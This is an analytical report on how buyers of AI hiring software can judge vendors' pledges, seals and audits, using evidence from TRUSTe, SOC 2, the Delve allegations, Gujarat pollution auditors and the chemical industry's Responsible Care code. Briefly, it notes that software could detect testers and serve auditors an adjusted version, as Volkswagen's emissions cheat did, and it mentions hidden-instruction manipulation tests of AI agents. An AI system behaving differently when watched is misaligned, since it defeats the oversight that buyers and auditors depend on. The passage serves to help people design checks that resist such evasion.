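Strictness also kept BBBOnline's privacy seal programme small. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones. The Better Business Bureau also had a separate reliability seal, with around 50,000 members whom it examined less closely. Edelman found these members somewhat less trustworthy than holders of the privacy seal.

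*Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008) compares programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that show the same trade-off. A company could join the 33/50 programme by sending a short letter promising to cut its releases of at least one of 17 chemicals by any amount. The EPA didn't check whether companies followed through, and about 1,300 joined. Performance Track had stricter entry requirements and offered bigger rewards, including fewer routine inspections, but had only about 550 members after eight years. Stricter entry may not explain the whole difference, since the EPA had invited about 8,000 companies to join 33/50.

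Buyers should not count the lack of a demanding seal against a small vendor. Most honest vendors will lack one too, perhaps because they can't spare the staff to apply.

### Whether the threat of expulsion changes who joins

Lenox and Nash (2003) tested the effect of expulsion by comparing four environmental programmes run by American trade associations, using a sample of more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) summarises the results. Cleaner firms were more likely to join one programme, but more polluting firms were more likely to join at least one other. Only the programmes that avoided this adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules.

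We would expect this from the example of the 1,000 vendors, but Lenox calls the explanation speculative. There were only four programmes, and they differed in many ways besides expulsion.

The causes are hard to separate in the case of the chemical distributors' association. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, reports that the association ended three companies' memberships in 1995 because they refused to send their policies to an outside verifier, and later ended nine more over on-site audits. The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical manufacturers, maintained that it had never expelled anyone, though some firms reportedly resigned under pressure to improve.

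But the distributors also had customers and suppliers to think about. Manufacturers were already auditing the distributors' facilities, each in its own way, and many distributors wanted a single audit instead. A careless distributor might have stayed away from the programme because it feared expulsion, or because it had already lost the suppliers that cared.

### Signs a buyer can look for

When a vendor shows a seal, a buyer can start by crossing out every entry requirement that the law already imposes. For example, TRUSTe's first listed rule was that sites must let people unsubscribe from emails, which was already federal law. The buyer should then check how vendors prove they meet the remaining rules. A body that certified hiring software could run its own bias test on each vendor's product, which would be much harder to fake than a signed form.

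The buyer can also ask how many applicants the body has refused, how many members it has expelled, and why. A new scheme with 20 members may have had no reason to expel anyone. It is harder to believe that a scheme with more than a thousand members has had almost none worth expelling. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in its first ten years. TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and by its own account none of them required a member to change anything. (The US government later brought its own case against TRUSTe.)

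Totals of refused or expelled firms are less useful if the body keeps the names secret, as the chemical distributors' association did. A buyer can still ask the vendor in writing whether any scheme has ever refused or expelled it.

A buyer can learn little from the price of joining alone. TRUSTe's top fee of $7,999 is less than a sixth of what the example vendor earns from an average customer, so one extra sale could pay for the seal whether or not the vendor ran its bias tests. A buyer learns more from whether rejected applicants get their money back. A very high fee might mainly keep out small honest vendors.

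Finally, the buyer can look up existing members in court records, regulators' decisions and the news, because firms that complied poorly in the past seldom follow through on new promises. Checking only a few members can miss the bad ones. If 5.4% of members were bad, as in TRUSTe's case, a random sample of 20 would contain no bad ones about a third of the time. A seal for AI vendors may have few enough members for a buyer to check them all. Checking some similar vendors outside the scheme also helps, because a scheme with a few bad members may be no worse than the market as a whole.

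## Finding out who checks and who pays the checker

A vendor that was honest when it joined a scheme can still break its promises later, so a buyer also needs to know whether anyone checks. Checking raises *q*, the chance of discovery. Suppose again that the example vendor saves $60,000 a year by skipping its bias tests, and that somebody acts on one discovered breach in five. If *q* is 10%, the pledge binds only if the vendor would lose more than $3 million, which exceeds its annual revenue, but raising *q* to 90% lowers that threshold to about $333,000.

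The buyer usually can't watch the checker either, and the checker's fee often comes from the company it is checking.

### Five levels of checking

Verification means that someone other than the vendor checks whether the vendor is keeping a promise. The table shows what each level could catch, starting with the vendor's own word, which involves no verification.

| Level | Quarterly bias tests | No training on customers' data | Human review of every rejection |
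|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own word | Nothing, unless a promised result fails to appear | Nothing | Nothing |
| A questionnaire | A vendor that can't give the date and result of its last test | A vendor that doesn't know what its supplier may do with the data | A vendor that can't say who does the reviewing |
| A document review | Missing test reports, or reports on an old model | A supplier contract that doesn't forbid training | Rejections with no entry in the log, or reviews that lasted two seconds |
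| A test of the system | Bias in the current software, whatever the reports claim | Very little | Software that sends a rejection before anyone has approved it |
| Repeated unannounced tests | Bias that arrives with a new model | Very little, unless inspectors can also search the vendor's files | Reviews that happen only when an auditor is due |

A questionnaire mostly catches vendors that are careless or unwilling to lie in writing. It works better if it requires dates and numbers, since a vendor can answer "How do you address bias?" with a paragraph of good intentions.

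A document review is more useful when the auditor chooses the documents. Suppose recruiters never opened 5% of the 120,000 applications that the example vendor's customers reject each year. An auditor who picks 60 rejections at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these unopened applications. If the vendor picks the 60, the auditor will probably find none. A dishonest vendor could forge the log, but the auditor can call a few recruiters and ask whether they remember doing the reviews.

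A tester can check the system without relying on the vendor's records by repeating the paired-name test for bias. This wouldn't show whether the vendor ran its own test last quarter, but most buyers care more about whether the software is biased. The tester could also submit an application from a clearly unqualified candidate when no recruiter is logged in and see whether a rejection arrives.

Testing is a poor way to check the promise about data, because a buyer can learn almost nothing from the scores about what the vendor did with old applications. The supplier's contract and the vendor's files are better evidence, so a more expensive check isn't better for every promise.

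Unannounced tests matter because software can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and cut their pollution only during them. A software vendor could do something similar more easily, for example by routing a known auditor's account to an adjusted version of the product. Testers can make this harder by using an ordinary customer's account. Repeated tests matter even when the vendor is honest, because its supplier may replace the model the week after a test.

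### What SOC 2 and the ISO certificates examine

When a buyer asks a small software company for proof of good practice, the company often sends a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, sets the criteria, and independent licensed accountants carry out the examination. The accountants consider controls related to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A control is a routine safeguard, such as removing a departing employee's access.

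The company being examined writes much of the report. It describes its own system, signs a statement that the description is accurate, and lists its controls. The accountant then designs and runs tests of those controls and writes the conclusions. Security is the only one of the five subjects that every report must cover, so a buyer who cares about privacy should check that the report covers privacy too.

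A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which may be as short as three months. In IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the security specialist Jeff Brown says a Type II report "was never meant to be a security guarantee". Such a report gives even less assurance about fairness. The accountant could find that the example vendor protects applications perfectly even if its software scores them unfairly.

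ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. ISO 42001, which PwC Canada (2026) calls an "AI management standard", is an international standard for how it manages the development and use of AI. To certify a company, an auditor checks that it identifies its risks, makes people responsible for them, keeps records, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

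Neither standard sets a maximum gap in pass rates between Black and White applicants. Suppose the example vendor finds a gap of two percentage points, records it, assigns it to an engineer and decides after a proper review that the gap is tolerable. The vendor might still qualify for an ISO 42001 certificate, because it has a working process for handling such problems. An employer or applicant might reasonably find the same gap unacceptable.

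These documents still have some value. A company with an ISO 42001 certificate has probably at least thought about who is responsible for bias. A SOC 2 report could support a pledge directly if the vendor asked the accountants to add criteria to the examination, such as whether the vendor ran a bias test every quarter. The report would then be evidence that the tests took place, but not that the software passed them or that the tests were any good.

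In October 2026 the AICPA published draft SOC 2 criteria with new points on subjects including AI governance, model monitoring, training data and the risks of automated decisions. According to Umesh, it will accept comments until 15 January 2027, and the final version would apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though firms could adopt it earlier. Such points usually guide an auditor's judgement and don't require a particular test, so even the new version may not include any measurement of bias.

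AIUC-1, a newer standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), does involve testing products. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors and holds the certificate, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios and tests of an AI agent's behaviour at least every quarter. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG put one of its products through more than 900 technical tests, covering false answers, unsafe content and attempts to manipulate the system with hidden instructions. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

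In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that the certification combines the two organisations' standards. This looks like an improvement on checking paperwork alone. But an employer would still need to ask whether any of the tests measured bias in hiring, since a product can resist every attempt at manipulation and still favour applicants with certain names.

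### The checks that TRUSTe missed

Even a sensible programme of checks is useless if the checker skips them. TRUSTe, whose privacy seals Edelman found on a disproportionate number of untrustworthy websites, told the public that it recertified every seal holder each year. According to Winston & Strawn's *Seal Program TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges* (2014), the annual check was supposed to cover, among other things, whether a company had changed its privacy policy and whether it was displaying the seal properly.

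In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over allegations that it had failed to carry out the annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit in their privacy policies. TRUSTe had supplied that wording before the change.

TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its checks, its corporate status and which companies took part in its programmes. It also had to keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years. The FTC approved the final order 5–0 in March 2015.

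TRUSTe responded that the missed checks were less than 10% of all the recertifications it conducted in the period. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the clients concerned had signed multi-year agreements and that TRUSTe had checked most of them every two years. If TRUSTe's figure is right, it did more than 10,000 of the checks it had promised, which makes the failure look less like a complete abandonment of the programme.

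But the explanation is also worrying, because it means the gaps weren't random. A client with a multiyear agreement might have guessed that nobody would look at its site in a given year. If TRUSTe had missed one check in ten at random, each client would still have faced a 90% chance of a check every year. Visitors couldn't tell whether a site had been checked that year, because the seal looked the same either way.

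MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reports that a coalition including the Center for Digital Democracy and the Consumer Federation of America called the $200,000 payment "far too low to deter future violations". The coalition also wanted TRUSTe to file detailed reports for 20 years and the FTC to publish those on children's privacy. The FTC refused and said the payment reflected "a significant portion" of what clients had paid TRUSTe for the reviews it failed to conduct.

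The critics seem to be right if we consider only the payment, which comes to at most $200 for each of 1,000 missed checks. A company that has to return only part of what it gained still profits, and having to return all of it would deter only a company that was certain to be caught. However, TRUSTe also suffered bad publicity, and breaking the final order could have cost it up to $16,000 per violation. If the FTC treated each missed check as a separate violation, another 1,000 could have cost up to $16 million. The settlement therefore deterred repeat offences much more strongly than first offences.

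### The accusations against Delve

Delve, a startup founded in 2023, sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former customer accused it of faking much of the process (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The author alleged that Delve supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote auditors' conclusions before any auditor had seen the evidence. Delve denies this.

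The accusations rest largely on a leaked spreadsheet with links to customers' draft reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. Two other passages, one ungrammatical and one close to meaningless, appeared in 492 and 493 of them. People have therefore described the reports as nearly identical.

The shared sentences don't prove much by themselves. Delve argues in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that overlap between reports is to be expected because customers adopt a standard set of controls. It also says that it doesn't issue reports, but gives customers a draft to edit, and that independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. Customers can choose an auditor from Delve's network or find their own.

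The identical test results are harder to explain. DeepDelver found the same conclusions in all 259 Type II reports, including a sentence with a missing word. Every report stated that the auditor could not test how the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. If each company had a 90% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so is about one in 700 billion. If these drafts reflected real tests, at least one should have recorded a lost customer.

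DeepDelver anticipated that Delve could say the auditors corrected these drafts later, so it compared drafts with final reports that companies had published. It alleged that they differed only in the auditor's digital signature. The best evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which should record what they tested and when.

Delve later offered its customers free repeat audits, free penetration tests (in which security specialists try to break into a system) and formal letters from auditors. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". It was removing some audit firms from its network and had halted automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik also maintained that the accusations were part of a smear campaign by someone who had bought Delve's service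 under false pretences and stolen its data.

Even if that is true, it wouldn't show whether the reports were sound, since a thief can steal genuine documents. Kaushik's statement describes the spreadsheet as Delve's own, so its existence isn't really in dispute. Delve also accepts that it supplied templates and draft reports. The main disagreement is over whether the auditors did their own tests. The offer of free repeat audits doesn't settle this, because a company might make the same offer to calm customers even if their original audits were fine.

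Some of Delve's partners cut ties before the fraud accusations were resolved. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* reports that Y Combinator, a startup investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. In *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*, Hills reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed the firm had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three customers, Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, that announced they were moving to rivals. None of them had to prove fraud before acting, so their decisions are evidence of lost confidence but don't establish that Delve committed fraud.

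DeepDelver's account of selling software with a Delve report suggests that buyers may learn more from a single request for the evidence behind a claim than from a compliance badge, whether or not the wider accusations are true. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's platform produced a public page listing security measures before the company had done any work on them. Some large buyers only noted that a report existed. Others asked for the latest penetration test, which the company had never had, and some of those deals fell through. Sulat's *The $300 million compliance factory that certified nothing* suggests that most buyers never request the full report, which might run to 80 pages, or don't read it if they do.

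### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

TRUSTe was paid by the companies it certified, and a SOC 2 auditor normally is too. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee. To measure how much this matters, researchers would ideally take a group of similar companies, change who pays the auditors for some of them, and independently check the accuracy of all the audits.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the factories chose their own auditors and paid them directly. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly place about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years.

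Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat rate from a central pool, so a factory could no longer reward a friendly auditor or dismiss a strict one. Technical staff also revisited a random sample of factories and measured the pollution again. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, the audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

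Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests the old system's main problem was the auditors' incentives, not a shortage of honest or competent people.

Better auditing also led the factories to pollute less. Emissions fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between factories, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

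The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Random assignment might do little if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecking might work even if factories still paid their auditors. The factories also faced a regulator that could shut them down. An accurate audit of an AI vendor's voluntary pledge might change much less if only the vendor's chief executive reads it.

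Financial incentives affect some auditors more than others. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients loses little if it fails one of them, and it has a licence and reputation to protect. A small certifier that gets most of its work from one software platform could lose that work after a few strict audits. DeepDelver alleges that more than 99% of Delve's customers went through just two audit firms over six months. Delve says that the firms in its network are established and also work with other platforms.

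Buyers of AI products could copy parts of the Gujarat system. If an independent bias test costs $20,000, that is 40% of what an average customer pays the example vendor, so no single customer is likely to commission one. Split among all 40 customers, the test would cost each of them $500, or 1% of their fees. A group of buyers such as the GovAI Coalition could keep a list of qualified testers, pick one at random for each vendor and pay a fixed fee from a common fund. Each buyer would be tempted to let the others pay, so the group might have to share the results only with contributors.

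The vendor itself could also pay into the fund. That seems acceptable as long as the vendor can't choose the tester, change the fee or withhold the next job.

### The European rule on sustainability labels

European Union law requires an outside checker for some labels. Directive 2024/825, which applies from 27 September 2026, bans companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or a certification scheme supports it. The scheme must publish its requirements, be open to any company that meets them, and have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label when a company breaks the rules. A third party independent of both the company and the scheme's owner must monitor compliance.

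A scheme like TRUSTe's would have trouble meeting this standard, because TRUSTe both owned the seal and monitored the companies that held it. Under the directive, someone else would have to do the monitoring, but the company with the label could still pay for it, so the rule deals with only part of the conflict of interest that the researchers found in Gujarat.

The directive probably won't help the example vendor's customers, because it protects consumers and the vendor sells to employers. It covers only labels about environmental or social characteristics. Its introduction counts equal treatment as a social characteristic, so a "fair AI" badge on a consumer app might fall within it. A vendor that writes "we test for bias every quarter" in ordinary text doesn't need a certificate, though other law may apply if the statement is false.

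Employers can still apply the directive's test when a vendor shows them a badge. They can ask for the published requirements, the procedure for withdrawing the badge and the name of the independent monitor, because a badge that lacks all three provides little assurance.

### What to ask about the auditor

A buyer can send a vendor these questions before relying on any report or certificate. They don't require technical knowledge, and a vendor that has had a proper audit should be able to answer most of them in an afternoon.

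- **Who chose the auditor, and who pays?** The vendor will often have done both, which isn't disqualifying. It is more worrying if a compliance platform chose the auditor and sends it most of its work. IANS recommends asking whether the two have any business relationship and how many clients the auditor handles in a year.
- **May we read the whole report?** The vendor may want a confidentiality agreement first, which is reasonable. The buyer should look for the product's name, the dates covered and the list of tests. A report on the vendor's office network is little use to someone buying its hiring software.
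- **Which of your promises did the auditor test?** For the example vendor, an honest answer might be that the auditor checked the data promise and neither of the others.
- **Did the auditor design the tests and choose the samples?** IANS suggests getting confirmation in writing that the auditor did not start from conclusions that somebody else had drafted.
- **Who checks the auditor?** Licensed accountants sign SOC 2 reports, so a buyer can look up the licence. Accreditation bodies approve ISO certifiers. Sensiba, an audit firm, reports that the accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO 42001 accreditation only in September 2024, so even a good certifier may not have much experience.
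- **What did the auditor find wrong?** Most companies have some faults, and a report that describes two problems and their repair may be more reassuring than one that found none.
- **What did the audit cost, and how long did it take?** DeepDelver claims that a certification firm's director offered a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000 together. At $200 an hour, that would pay for ten hours' work on both.
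- **When is the next check, and will you know the date?** The vendor should also say whether a change of model triggers a new test.
- **If the auditor finds a broken promise, who will hear about it?** If only the vendor will, the audit may help an honest company correct its mistakes, but customers would have no chance to act on what the auditor found. A better arrangement is for the auditor to send its findings to customers at the same time as the vendor.

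## Looking for a penalty, with evidence from the chemical industry

When an auditor finds that a vendor has broken a promise, the vendor loses nothing until somebody imposes a sanction, such as a fine, expulsion from a scheme or a cancelled contract.

Sanctions matter especially when many vendors sign the same code, because all of them benefit from the trust that each one's good conduct earns. A vendor can therefore free-ride, benefiting from the code's reputation without doing the work of complying with it.

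Suppose 50 vendors like the example vendor adopt a code that requires quarterly bias tests, which cost each vendor $60,000 a year. Each vendor that runs the tests makes buyers trust the code a little more, which adds $200,000 a year to the members' combined profits, or $4,000 each. If all 50 run the tests, each spends $60,000 and gains $200,000. But a vendor that quietly stops saves $60,000 and loses only $4,000. Every member has the same incentive to stop, and if they all do, the code becomes worthless.

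A large enough fine can remove the incentive to skip tests. If the scheme catches half of the vendors that skip their tests, any fine above $112,000 makes the expected fine larger than the $56,000 a vendor gains by skipping.

Very large companies may behave well without a fine. A vendor with a third of the market might receive a third of the $200,000, or about $67,000, and would run the tests even if nobody else did. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, suggest that DuPont had a similar reason to join the chemical industry's code. They also warn that a code can hide bad companies by making them look like good ones to outsiders.

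### Bhopal and Responsible Care

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* reports that the leak killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people and injured many thousands more.

The disaster also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled learning that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King tested this idea by tracking how the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations responded to 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that had injured or killed someone. The company responsible for an accident lost an average of about 1% of its expected market value within five days. Accidents also hurt other firms' shares, and did so more after Bhopal than before it.

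The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in 1989 with a programme named Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt its ten principles and six codes of practice. The codes listed more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours.

The codes set no targets for results, however. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but let each company decide how much to reduce. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

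Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. Nobody outside the company had to check it. The association's policy was to expel any company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It relied on offers of help and on embarrassment at meetings of chief executives, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

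In *Policing Pollution*, an early critique written for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Gunningham (1994) listed collective action problems, of which free-riding is the standard example, among the code's faults.

### Members cleaned up more slowly

King and Lenox could test whether the code worked because US law requires many factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. The researchers used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, and compared members of the association with chemical firms outside it. Only 130 firms in the data took part in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 did by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

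Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so when adding up emissions, the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that companies must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

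Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, but members cut theirs no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms sped up.

King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the code did harm, but are more confident that it didn't help. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, members' worse performance relative to other firms was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox also consider whether members simply reported their pollution more carefully.

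Another possibility is that the code improved non-members rather than members. Once the big companies had signed, campaigners and regulators may have paid more attention to those that hadn't. This would help people living near a factory, but not a buyer who had chosen a supplier because it was a member.

### Allowing for who joined

Companies that find pollution hard to cut might join a programme to learn from others. They would then improve slowly with or without the programme, and comparing them with non-members would make it look less effective than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this bias using data on 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001.

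The researchers looked for instrumental variables, which here means facts that would affect whether a company joined but not how much a particular plant polluted. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes joining Responsible Care more attractive to Dow. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The researchers used such differences to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For firms with only one plant, they relied on other facts, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

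The method assumes that a company doesn't transfer cheap pollution-cutting techniques between its plants. Statistical checks gave no sign that the instruments were invalid, but such checks can't prove validity.

Without the correction, members' plants seemed to emit roughly a quarter more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants, but the correction reduced the gap to about 5%, which could easily be due to chance. A large part of the apparent harm therefore came from the kind of company that joined. Any benefit from joining was probably small, since the corrected estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase.

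In several versions of the analysis that looked at separate blocks of years, members' pollution per employee was 7% to 9% higher than that of equivalent plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution per employee by about 6% a year, so joining the programme would have cancelled at least a year's progress. These results were significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually prefer. With a larger sample, the same researchers later estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% on average. The size of the estimate seems to depend on the sample and method, but neither analysis showed that the code reduced pollution on average.

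Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that joining could make a company pollute more because regulators watch members less closely, or because the company treats joining as a substitute for cleaning up. Their study wasn't designed to test either explanation.

The code does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm did less damage to other firms' share prices after Responsible Care began. Fading memories of Bhopal could explain some of the change. But accidents at member firms in particular became less damaging to the rest of the industry, and fading memories alone wouldn't explain that. A buyer therefore can't infer from an industry's improved reputation that its members have improved their conduct.

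### A better result for accidents

The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care comes from the same two researchers. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted only accidents in which at least one person died or three went to hospital.

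That figure is probably too high. Slides accompanying the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 a year compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit depends on a model in which members' plants would have had 4.31 without the code, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. Members' plants were bigger and had more to go wrong, but a fourfold difference still seems large. The result was also significant only at the 10% level. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a smaller benefit of 0.66 accidents avoided per 100 plants. Even this would be worth having, since the researchers value the losses avoided at $180 million a year.

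If the code did prevent accidents, why didn't it reduce pollution? Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that companies benefit financially from safety. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and raises its insurance costs, and workers have good reason to cooperate with safety rules. Managers can also make a plant safer partly by giving it more attention, which they may do when the chief executive has to sign a form. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

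This suggests asking whether the vendor would want to keep each promise in a pledge anyway. A promise to protect customers' data from hackers resembles accident prevention, because a theft would be a disaster for the vendor too. Bias testing looks more like pollution control, because the vendor pays and outsiders get most of the benefit, so a code without penalties is less likely to make the vendor do it.

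The accident benefit may also have been temporary. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* and found no significant reduction in accidents. They suggest that the code helped only its early adopters, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

The trade association, the American Chemistry Council, now makes much stronger claims for its members, advertising a worker safety rate three times better than the chemical industry's overall rate. This may well be true, but a simple comparison can't show whether the code made members safer or whether safer companies joined.

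### Adding outside auditors

Responsible Care later added the outside checks it had lacked. In 1996 the association began sending teams of industry peers to review members, but these reviews were not audits. Li and colleagues describe a telephone test that suggests the reviews achieved little. In 1992 a campaign group called 192 facilities with nine questions about policies that the code required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the test in 1998, just 25% of facilities were able and willing to provide the information.

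From 2005, members had to obtain certificates from independent auditors and renew them every three years. Quality Digest reported that the rule covered headquarters and plants, and that the association would publish each company's performance data. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System*, members must now pass their audits on a set timetable, and a national accreditation body oversees the auditors.

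This is much closer to what critics had asked for, but researchers have not found that it made a difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other firms before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Li and colleagues cited an earlier draft of the emissions paper that reported a reduction, but the published version did not.

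A study can miss a small benefit, particularly for rare events like serious accidents, but the two results make it hard to argue that Responsible Care needed only an auditor. One likely reason is that the auditors certify a management system, as ISO 42001 auditors do, so a plant may pass even if it emits more than its neighbours. In Gujarat, where better audits did reduce pollution, the auditors measured emissions against a legal limit and the regulator could close a factory that exceeded it.

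The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, a reader can't tell whether 6% is good. The whole industry's emissions fell by almost half even during the years when King and Lenox found members lagging.

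The later studies limit King and Lenox's conclusion but don't overturn it. A code without penalties may do some good, at least for a while, where members gain from following it. None of the studies shows that the chemical industry's code reduced pollution, which is the more relevant result for promises that mainly protect outsiders.

### Inspections, threats and past records

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, give reasons to doubt that a big enough penalty is all a pledge needs. They studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and asked when a facility that had committed to self-regulation went on to improve its compliance.

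Facilities followed through on their commitments more often when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

The finding about close watching fits the rule that a pledge binds when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it, because inspections raise *q*, the chance of discovery. The finding about threats is harder to explain with this rule, because if only fear of punishment mattered, a threatened company should behave at least as well as one that volunteered.

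Short and Toffel's explanation is that companies also act on a sense of what they ought to do, and that some kinds of enforcement can undermine that sense. A manager who signed to end a threat may feel the job is done once the inspector leaves, while one who signed because the company believed in the commitment may keep working on it. But regulators may mostly threaten companies that already have problems, in which case the threat could be a sign of a company's reluctance rather than the cause of it.

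When a regulator tells a company to sign a pledge or face an investigation, the company can escape the threat by signing, whereas a penalty for breaking the pledge gives it a reason to comply. Short and Toffel's finding is therefore a warning about pressuring companies to sign, and isn't good evidence against penalties for breach. They also conclude that self-regulation can't replace traditional enforcement.

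Whether a pledge works therefore depends on more than sanctions. A penalty does little if nobody inspects, and it is needed more when the company never wanted to make the promise. This is a problem for AI pledges because few vendors face inspections like those at a chemical plant. A scheme for hiring software would have to do most of the inspecting itself.

Buyers can also apply these findings to a single vendor by asking what prompted its pledge and checking the dates. A vendor that began publishing bias tests two years before any customer asked for them deserves more trust than one that signed a code the week after a regulator's letter arrived. A record of broken promises should count heavily against a vendor, even if its new pledge is well written. The chemical industry gives a further reason for schemes to have real penalties, since Lenox and Nash found that programmes that had expelled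 members did not attract the dirtiest firms.

### What a real penalty looks like

Many codes say that members "may face action" if they break the rules. The 50 vendors in the earlier example could adopt something more definite:

> A member breaks this code if it publishes no bias result within 30 days of the end of a quarter, or moves customers to a new model without testing it. A panel of three people with no financial ties to any member decides each case within 60 days. We publish the member's name, the decision and the reasons. For a first breach, the member forfeits its $120,000 deposit. For a second, it also loses its membership for two years.

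The written grounds make clear what counts as a breach. Under Responsible Care, a company risked expulsion only if it "persistently" acted against the code, and a company with ten years of slow progress could still argue that it was moving toward compliance. A vendor that has missed a publication date would find it much harder to dispute the breach.

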